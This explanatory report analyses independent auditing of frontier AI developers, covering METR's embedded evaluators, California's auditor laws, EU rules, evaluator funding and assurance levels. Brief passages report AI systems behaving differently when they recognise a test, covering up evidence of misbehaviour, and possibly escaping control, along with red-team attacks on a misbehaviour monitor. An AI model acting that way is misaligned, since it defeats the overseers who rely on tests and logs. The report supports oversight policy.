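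In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation confirmed this. It also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside body, but it has not published its evidence.

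Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the three researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favourably. But OpenAI's account is hard to test while the company keeps the details private. Either way, an employee who does not know what OpenAI objected to may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

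A written rule would reduce this problem. OpenAI could specify what staff may share with a named evaluator and through which channels, and have someone outside the company hear complaints that an employee broke the rule. Employees who followed the rule could then speak without fear of dismissal, and OpenAI could more easily prove a real breach.

The three wrote to OpenAI, asking it to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

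That work has not stopped so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff will talk to evaluators now. UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had apparently not published comparable terms by early November.

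Google, Meta and xAI seem to have done less, and none appears to have announced embedded evaluators. All three signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to independent evaluations. Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's pilot, and xAI has given METR access and tokens.

### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Supervisors of large banks use teams of examiners, rotate their staff and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects METR's six employees to spend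 most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and would prefer the team to grow as Anthropic's models become more capable.

He is right about the amount of work. The November assessment took 11 weeks to address one broad question. If half of the embedded team spent 11 weeks on each such question, the six of them could answer about nine a year:

2 × 52 / 11 ≈ 9

They would then have no time left to investigate incidents or follow up earlier findings.

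Whether this is enough depends on how the team chooses what to examine. Suppose that five internal documents reveal a serious problem, and that the team has time to read a random tenth of all documents. The chance that it reads at least one of the five is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If there is also a 50% chance that an employee who knows about the problem will tell the team, the team's chance of finding out rises to about 70%. A small team so depends heavily on employees who are willing to talk, which is why the dismissals at OpenAI matter for evaluators elsewhere. Adding evaluators would also help, but Anthropic could add dozens without giving any of them an independent right to stay.

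A bank supervisor sends bank examiners, so the bank cannot choose other examiners or ask them to leave. This difference from METR matters more than the difference in numbers. John Strand, who owns another security company, nevertheless welcomed Anthropic's decision as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for, and hoped it would become standard. The arrangement is much better than a developer's unsupported word but far weaker than bank supervision.

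The table rates three of METR's projects on the conditions that made auditors more or less credible in other industries.

| Condition | Embedded team at Anthropic | November assessment of Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: Anthropic chose METR | Weak: Anthropic invited METR | Weak: OpenAI decided whom to admit |
| Payment | Fairly strong: no fee, but METR values continued access | Fairly strong, for the same reason | Fairly strong, for the same reason |
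| Other ties | Partial: shared offices and repeated work together | Partial: repeated work together | Partial: METR also does other work with OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | Strong for an outsider, but only six people | Strong, though Anthropic supplied most of the data and limited the interviews | Partial: internal records of one incident |
| Disputed findings | Partial: no veto and narrow redactions, to which METR can object | Weak: METR could state its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public evidence | Unclear: OpenAI later dismissed METR's main contact and disputes his account of why |
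| Licensing and inspection | Weak: no regulator inspects METR's files | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, for the same reason |
| Publication and enforcement | Partial: METR can publish without approval but cannot make Anthropic act | Partial: public conclusions, but little of the best evidence | Partial: public findings, but no power to impose changes |

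## Rules and funding for auditors of AI developers

METR can examine Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it to. A law could require developers to undergo audits, and could also specify who may audit them and who pays. California, home to several of the largest AI companies, has so far legislated mainly on who may audit. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

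In 2025, California passed SB 53, which makes the largest frontier AI developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Who may audit in California

From 1 January 2029, California's *AB 1405* (reproduced by CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering with its Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework seems to qualify. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may not, unless a state law depends on the result.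 Much of what evaluators such as METR and SecureBio do could therefore not require registration.

To register, an auditor gives its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws it audits against and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also files its standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets, and explains why its methods should be considered accurate. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires every audit team to have the necessary skills, but it does not require the agency to check those skills before registering an auditor.

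The conflict rules are more demanding. An auditor may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee from the auditee does not count as one. It also may not audit a system that it materially designed, built or operated for the auditee, however long ago. Arthur Andersen's review of accounting methods it had recommended to Enron would probably have broken this rule. If someone had material responsibility at a developer for the subject of an audit, the auditor must wait 12 months after that person leaves the developer before assigning them to the audit.

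The law restricts moves from an auditor to a developer much less than moves the other way. An auditor's employee may not seek or accept a job with the developer while working on its audit, but may apply the day after the audit ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have prohibited taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted rule, an employee who hopes to join the developer still has a reason to please it throughout the audit.

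A longer wait might also deter some specialists from ever working for an auditor, and few people know this field well. Several contributors to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, have since changed employers. One went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, which advised on the state's latest AI proposals. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year wait for the people who lead an audit and none for junior staff.

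The auditor must give the auditee a report covering the scope, the results, the evidence for them and possible remedies for any deficiency. The auditor must state whether the auditee followed its own safety standards, so far as these fall within the scope. It must also describe anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gap in its evidence or access. The SEC recommended much the same after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

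But the report goes only to the auditee. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a developer can keep an unfavourable report private, and the disclosure of missing evidence reaches only the company that withheld it.

Enforcement depends on complaints. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the state's Attorney General. The law itself sets no fine and does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders will not have read the report, so complaints would have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Auditors must keep their reports and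 evidence for ten years, which would allow a future inspector to examine them.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they comply with their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market. These firms have long experience with independence rules, but an accounting licence is not evidence that they can audit AI systems.

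Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. If that cost were $2 million a year, 200 auditors would pay $10,000 each, but 20 would pay $100,000 each, which might deter a small non-profit. The agency can spend the fees only when the Legislature appropriates them.

### Designated verifiers and the courts

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditor, the IVO, which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending it. These procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The attack on METR in March 2026 shows why cybersecurity is included.

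An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't remove the prospect of future work. Suppose an IVO earns a flat fee of $2 million, and expects a 90% chance of another contract after a favourable report but only 50% after a critical one. A critical report would cost it, in expected fees for the following year alone,

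(0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million = $800,000

Developers' main reason to buy an audit is that it might help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit of that system to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version that offered developers much more protection. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise.

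Such a presumption could have made certificates valuable whatever they were worth as information. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of a $1 billion lawsuit, and a certificate cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The certificate is then worth $10 million to the developer even if the certifier barely looked at the model:

0.1 × (0.5 − 0.4) × $1 billion = $10 million

This is Partnoy's criticism of credit ratings, applied to AI. Under the enacted wording, a court can consider how thorough the audit was, which should make a superficial audit less useful but also gives developers less reason to pay for a good one. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear.

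The clause also gives weight to an audit whatever it found, so a developer could try to cite one that had exposed serious faults. The injured person's lawyers would presumably demand the report, and its list of deficiencies could help prove that the developer had known of the danger. Some companies may decide it is safer not to commission an audit.

The state also dropped a plan to define what a safe system is. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced safety standards, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the standards. An applicant now proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether they qualify. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the changes but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

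Once designated, an IVO sends the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about any developer. Readers could therefore learn that an IVO had started taking more money from one company, but not whether its findings about that company had become more favorable.

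### Proposals for compulsory verification

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The register must open by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. Mondaq's guide gives the May date for the register in one place, but the order sets that date only for the IVO criteria. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

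Newsom also asked the agency for recommendations on stronger laws. It had to consider whether every large frontier developer should host IVOs on its premises, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom released it two days later.

The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give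 state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends only that California *consider* having state officials assign auditors to developers.

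None of these proposals is law. The Legislature would have to pass them, and its members could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Newsom is also about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised in a written statement to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous systems, which are separate parts of the report.

Regulators who received the unredacted findings would be the second reader that METR's November assessment of Anthropic lacked. The state would need staff who could understand the findings. It would also need secure systems, because they would hold every developer's most sensitive information in one place.

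Requiring audits without assigning the auditors could make leniency worse. Developers would have to buy a favourable result from somebody, as New York's drivers must, and could choose the auditor most likely to provide it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. His account is more credible because it describes a pressure on his own employer. Assigning auditors would relieve much of this pressure, though Gujarat combined assignment with central payment and backchecks.

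### Illinois, New York, the European Union and Washington

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and does not require them to hire an auditor. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and requires annual audits from 2028. Illinois has concentrated on this requirement, whereas California has written detailed rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them.

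Annual audits suit company accounts better than AI models. If a developer releases a model every three months and the auditor visits each December, three of the year's four models will already be in use when the audit begins. An annual audit can still establish whether the developer followed its own procedures, but an evaluator can stop a dangerous release only by testing the model beforehand, as California's November proposals envisage.

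The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI links outside evaluation to model releases. It covers models powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator but could not find one.

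The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason not to help the market for evaluators grow. A developer might also reject every candidate as unqualified. This would be harder to justify if there were a public list of recognised evaluators, which California's IVO scheme could become.

No US federal law yet requires audits of AI developers. The Frontier Act is still a bill, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A company that signed it and then appointed a weak auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

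The table compares the California and EU schemes.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | California's November proposals | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory for developers | No | No | Yes, if enacted | For signatories, with exceptions |
| Who selects | The auditee | The auditee | The auditee, unless the state takes over assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The auditee, at a reasonable rate | The auditee, at market rates that do not depend on the result | The developer | Not prescribed |
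| Independence test | No impairing interests, no review of the auditor's own work, a 12-month bar on recent employees | No operational or management dependence on the auditee, and freedom from its control | A condition of keeping the licence | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
| Publication of findings | None required | None required | Unredacted findings go to state regulators | Developers report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
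| Penalty | Auditor loses its registration and may face the Attorney General | IVO loses its designation | IVO loses its licence | Developers face fines under the AI Act |

The penalties in the three California columns apply to the auditor. The AI Act instead penalizes the developer, with fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act itself, and a developer that ignores the code can still try to prove another way that it complies with the Act.

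### Who pays for evaluations now

AI evaluators depend on a mix of donations, fees and free services. METR relies on donations but also accepts help from developers. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of AI models) that OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

That is about 0.6% of the $71 million that donors had recently promised METR, so it could have paid for the credits itself. An evaluator with a $2 million budget would have spent a fifth of it on this investigation. Smaller evaluators may therefore have to either accept a developer's credits or leave large incidents for others to investigate.

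The credits also paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Such a model might share the attackers' blind spots or fail to flag some of their behaviour as a problem. Investigators could guard against this by repeating part of the analysis by hand or with another company's model. They would find it harder to pay a rival for that second analysis if their budget comes from the developer under investigation.

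Commercial evaluators sell their tests instead, often to the developers. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Such investment can pay for specialists and equipment without a donor's support, but investors expect sales to grow. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one as a customer could severely hurt an evaluator's business.

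A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any single developer. According to CalMatters, California's November report suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service, not to the auditors.

CalCompute could still help evaluators a little, because legislators intended it to support safety testing as well as research. Evaluators could use it to study AI models that developers have released for anyone to run. They couldn't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models there unless those companies provided them, so CalCompute would not have replaced the free credits in the Hugging Face investigation.

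A surcharge on audit fees is also a poor way to raise money for safety, because developers that bought more thorough audits would pay more. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay $500,000 on a $5 million audit and $100,000 on a $1 million audit. If audits remained voluntary, a developer that bought none would pay nothing.

A levy on revenue, or on the computing power used to train models, would avoid this. At a rate of 0.1%, developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would pay $100 million a year, and none could reduce its share by choosing a cheaper audit. A fund could use the money to pay evaluators, cover their computing costs and hire others to repeat some of the tests. Developers would be paying for audits of their rivals and would object to that, but a serious accident at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

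### A market in licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the November report, has long argued for private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

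Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough experts or rewrite detailed rules quickly enough to keep up with AI. They argue that competing private regulators would have a reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, makes a similar case for independent verifiers. Clark has an interest in the proposal because his company would be a customer in such a market, but that does not refute the argument. Governments do struggle to recruit these specialists, and no regulator has much experience testing frontier models.

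Scholl objects that the market would reward verifiers for being fast and lenient. A developer about to release a model wants permission quickly. Suppose each day of delay costs it $2 million, and a thorough verifier needs 20 days longer than a superficial one. The thorough check would then cost the developer an extra $40 million in delay, which the verifier could not offset even by waiving its fee.

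The evidence on competition mostly supports Scholl. Competition made both corporate credit ratings and New York's emissions tests more lenient, and an AI developer with a model to sell would also want a favorable result more than an accurate one.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is the government's power to withdraw licences. It works only if the government can recognise a bad verifier, and disasters are too rare to reveal one. Suppose a good verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. With five clients over five years, the chance that a verifier sees no disaster at all is

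0.99²⁵ ≈ 78% for the good one and 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60% for the lenient one

Most lenient verifiers would have a perfect record after five years, so the government would have to repeat some of their tests instead of waiting for accidents.

The state would also have to repeat many of the audits, because each verifier has so few clients to lose. If only six companies develop frontier models, a verifier that covers for one has at most five others. Leaving fines aside, the earlier formula for reputation implies that losing all five would deter it only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Suppose the six developers undergo a total of 24 audits a year, and reviewers who repeat an audit recognise a false clean report four times in five. The state would then have to repeat more than a quarter of the audits, or at least seven a year. That is a modest programme, although no government could afford to repeat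 the same share of audits for thousands of factories.

The threat to withdraw a licence has to be believable too. If California licensed only two IVOs, closing one would leave every developer dependent on the other, so officials might hesitate, as they have with the large accounting firms. Licensing several smaller IVOs would make it easier to close a bad one, but it would also give developers more chances to shop for a lenient opinion, unless developers had to disclose earlier refusals, as makers of medical devices must in the EU.

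If the state assigned the verifiers, developers could not shop for lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment does not reward better auditors, but the state could give more work to verifiers whose results are confirmed when someone repeats their tests. Verifiers would still compete, as Hadfield and Clark want, but they would compete on accuracy. The state would also need to know what an accurate evaluation of an AI model looks like, which is much harder to establish than the amount of dust in a chimney.

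## Standards and measurement in AI audits

Even an auditor assigned by the state, with no ties to a frontier AI developer and full access to its systems, might be unable to say whether the developer's models are safe. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks specific claims against settled rules. If a company reports €1.9 billion in a trust account, accounting rules define what counts as cash, and a genuine bank can confirm the balance. DeAngelo defines audit quality as discovering a breach and reporting it, which assumes that the auditor can recognize a breach.

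AI developers' safety claims are rarely precise. A developer might claim that the risk of losing control of a model is low. Loss of control can mean that people cannot monitor or correct what an AI system does, or that the system resists their oversight. To check the claim, an auditor would need to know what "low" means and how to measure the risk, and nobody has settled either.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both widely accepted and sufficiently detailed. Laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy but set few standards for what it must contain, so an auditor can confirm that the developer followed its policy without knowing whether the policy is good enough. Testing methods were also changing so fast that NIST, the American standards institute, planned a draft standard for AI testing that would not prescribe particular methods.

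### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

In September 2026, AI companies and researchers were discussing how outsiders could verify developers' safety promises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that much of this talk was premature. She was giving her own views, not METR's.

Her first reason is that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She also points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is unreliable, because nobody knows whether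 AI systems will suddenly speed up their own development.

Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people would first have to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them.

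She expects three benefits from publication. Companies find it hard to discuss safety methods with their rivals in private, but could copy the published ones that work. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from speed, could join the debate over standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

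Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from its evidence. Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible. For example, METR described its methods in its Hugging Face report but did not publish the code or the prompts it gave to AI models. METR's November report on Anthropic fell much further short of her aim because most of its best evidence was redacted.

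### The case for audits now

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter a week before Cotra's post. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called on every frontier AI company to admit outside evaluators. They set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company and receive no reward that depends on their findings.
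- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and evidence, subject to limited and temporary redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a harsh report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

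Brundage, who signed the letter, and his co-authors had already argued in January that publication alone could not create justified trust. They cited the need for secrecy and pointed out that most readers would need an expert to interpret the details. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, which would gain influence or income if audits became compulsory, but the argument is sound. A regulator who has to decide next month whether a model is safe to release also can't wait for scientists to agree on a standard.

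The two sides partly agree. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, and the signatories want evaluators to publish their evidence. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules. Cotra's objection is much stronger against an overall certificate of safety. If people treat such a certificate as proof before anyone can measure the risk, it may mainly protect the developer, especially where courts can consider an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly argues that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

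Developers have been less definite about when they want outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several of them, says its members use third-party assessments to confirm or supplement their own "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

### Four levels of assurance

Two AI audits may involve very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

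| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
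| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; some access to the model's internal workings, training records and staff in several departments | Careless practices; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
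| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on its own evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds an oversight body that reads the unredacted report and can inspect the audit, and it requires that someone other than the company pay the auditor. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even parties who expect cheating, such as the United States and China if they ever agreed on safety limits.

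Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and cited METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

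In its 11-week assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but the assessment covered only one question and Anthropic limited the interviews. METR's embedded team can stay longer and see more, but it still falls short of AAL-3 because it cannot see model architecture and no oversight body inspects its work. At the end of 2025, most other evaluators could only use a model as an ordinary customer would.

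A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. Much of the extra work at the top levels goes into ruling out deception, but an auditor could be certain that a developer has hidden nothing and still not know how likely its next model is to escape human control.

### Auditors who own shares

Many people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have worked for a developer, and many own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They propose barring only the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor.

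This is weaker than the American rule for financial audits, which bars the whole audit team from owning a client's shares. A specialist with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a harsh report lowered the share price by 5%, and the lead auditor might depend entirely on that specialist's judgement. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could serve as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might discourage this but would not prevent it.

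Former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for an auditor to keep such shares during a short transition, but it will be less convincing for companies that list their shares on a stock exchange. Shares in a rival can also bias an auditor, who may profit from a harsh report.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes it hard to limit an auditor's dependence on one client. In other fields, a client usually raises concern when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, and who charged each the same fee, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also find clients outside frontier AI, provided it did not neglect its most difficult work.

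### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The evaluator must be free to choose its methods, and its pay must not depend on the result. It also fills in a checklist about its access, any restrictions on what it could publish, and its possible conflicts of interest. For example, it must disclose whether it depends financially on the developer and whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

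NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a disclosure by SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio, which reduced the scope of its work, ended up with four. A reader who knows this can give a reassuring result less weight.

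*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. The employment question on its checklist covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who has just left the developer or is discussing a job there. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks about a job at Anthropic, yet "No" was the correct answer to the question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have stayed silent. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period.

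AEF-1 also requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, would be one of its embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman compares the rule with that of two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing product join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

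A better questionnaire would do less to address his other objection, that evaluators may soften a report to protect their future access. AEF-1 is a voluntary minimum standard. It helps readers discount a report by revealing conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prevent those conflicts.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows why the Forum asked for more than disclosure in its letter. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Under the letter's first condition, Accenture would probably be ineligible if that work is significant.

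### From tests to real use

However independent an evaluator is, its tests cover only a tiny share of the ways people will use a model. Suppose it runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous response. It can then be 95% confident that the model responds dangerously to fewer than about one in 1,000 similar requests:

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A model that answered 10 million such requests a day could still give almost 10,000 dangerous responses. The evaluator would need about 3 million tests to bring the limit down to one in a million. An evaluator with enough money could pay for those tests, but the calculation holds only if they resemble real use.

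Often nobody knows whether the results of an AI test are informative about situations the test did not cover. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that they are. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, said the problem grows as tests move from a single model to a larger system and then to several AI agents working together, because more things can affect the result.

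Evaluators can at least describe what they tried to measure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. A test with ordinary questions may show little about what a skilled criminal could do with the same model.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The problem resembles that of an announced factory visit, except that the evaluator may not know whether the model has recognised the test.

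Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it identifies as tests. The evaluator again runs 3,000 tests.

| Tests the model does not recognise | Chance that the evaluator sees any misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| None | 0% |

A clean result would be strong evidence in the first row and worthless in the last, and evaluators cannot reliably tell which row applies. Running more of the same tests would not help if the model recognised them all. Records of real use might help, but METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers also need to protect the tools that record what those systems do.

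Testing is still informative. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to serve a very long-term goal. But an auditor can't assume this will hold for the next models.

### Models that change after the audit

An AI audit can also go out of date within days. Even if a developer leaves the model unchanged, relaxing a filter, giving it a new tool or altering its standing instructions can affect how the model behaves. An auditor might also examine a company's best-behaved product while the company uses a riskier model internally.

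Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor could review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine a new model when the company trains or releases it, and use software to monitor daily behaviour. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed. This approach would be much better than the annual audits Illinois has chosen, but experts do not yet agree on how large a change should cancel a certificate.

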